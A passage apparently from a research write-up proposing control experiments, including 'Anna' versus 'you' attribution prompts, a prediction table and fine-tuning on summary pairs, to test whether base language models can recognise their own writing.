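As a better control, a researcher could give the base model a prompt containing several of its own texts, labelled as the work of "Anna", along with texts by other writers, and ask which of two new texts Anna wrote. The researcher would use a second prompt to ask which of the two "you" wrote. The table shows what each explanation predicts if there is no other problem.

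| Test | No information | Can't follow the question | "You" not linked to its output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained on its activations | Fails | Works | Works |
| "Which did Anna write?" | Fails | Fails | Works |
| "Which did you write?" | Fails | Fails | Fails |

A base model that recognised Anna's writing but not its own would be missing only the step from "Anna wrote this" to "I wrote this". The examples must not use the word "you", because that would teach the link the experiment is meant to test.

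Researchers could also train models to recognise their own text. Tagade and colleagues gave tuned models further fine-tuning on 2,000 pairs of summaries, one by the model and one by Claude, with a label showing which was the model's own. They note that researchers disagree about whether success counts as self-knowledge. A model could learn to reject Claude's style from these pairs without learning anything about its own.

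Training a base model in the same way would show how easily it can learn the link, provided the other texts came from many authors. For comparison, a second copy could learn to pick out another model's texts instead. If both copies learned equally fast, the first would have learned to attach "you" to a style, as it could with any other author's style.
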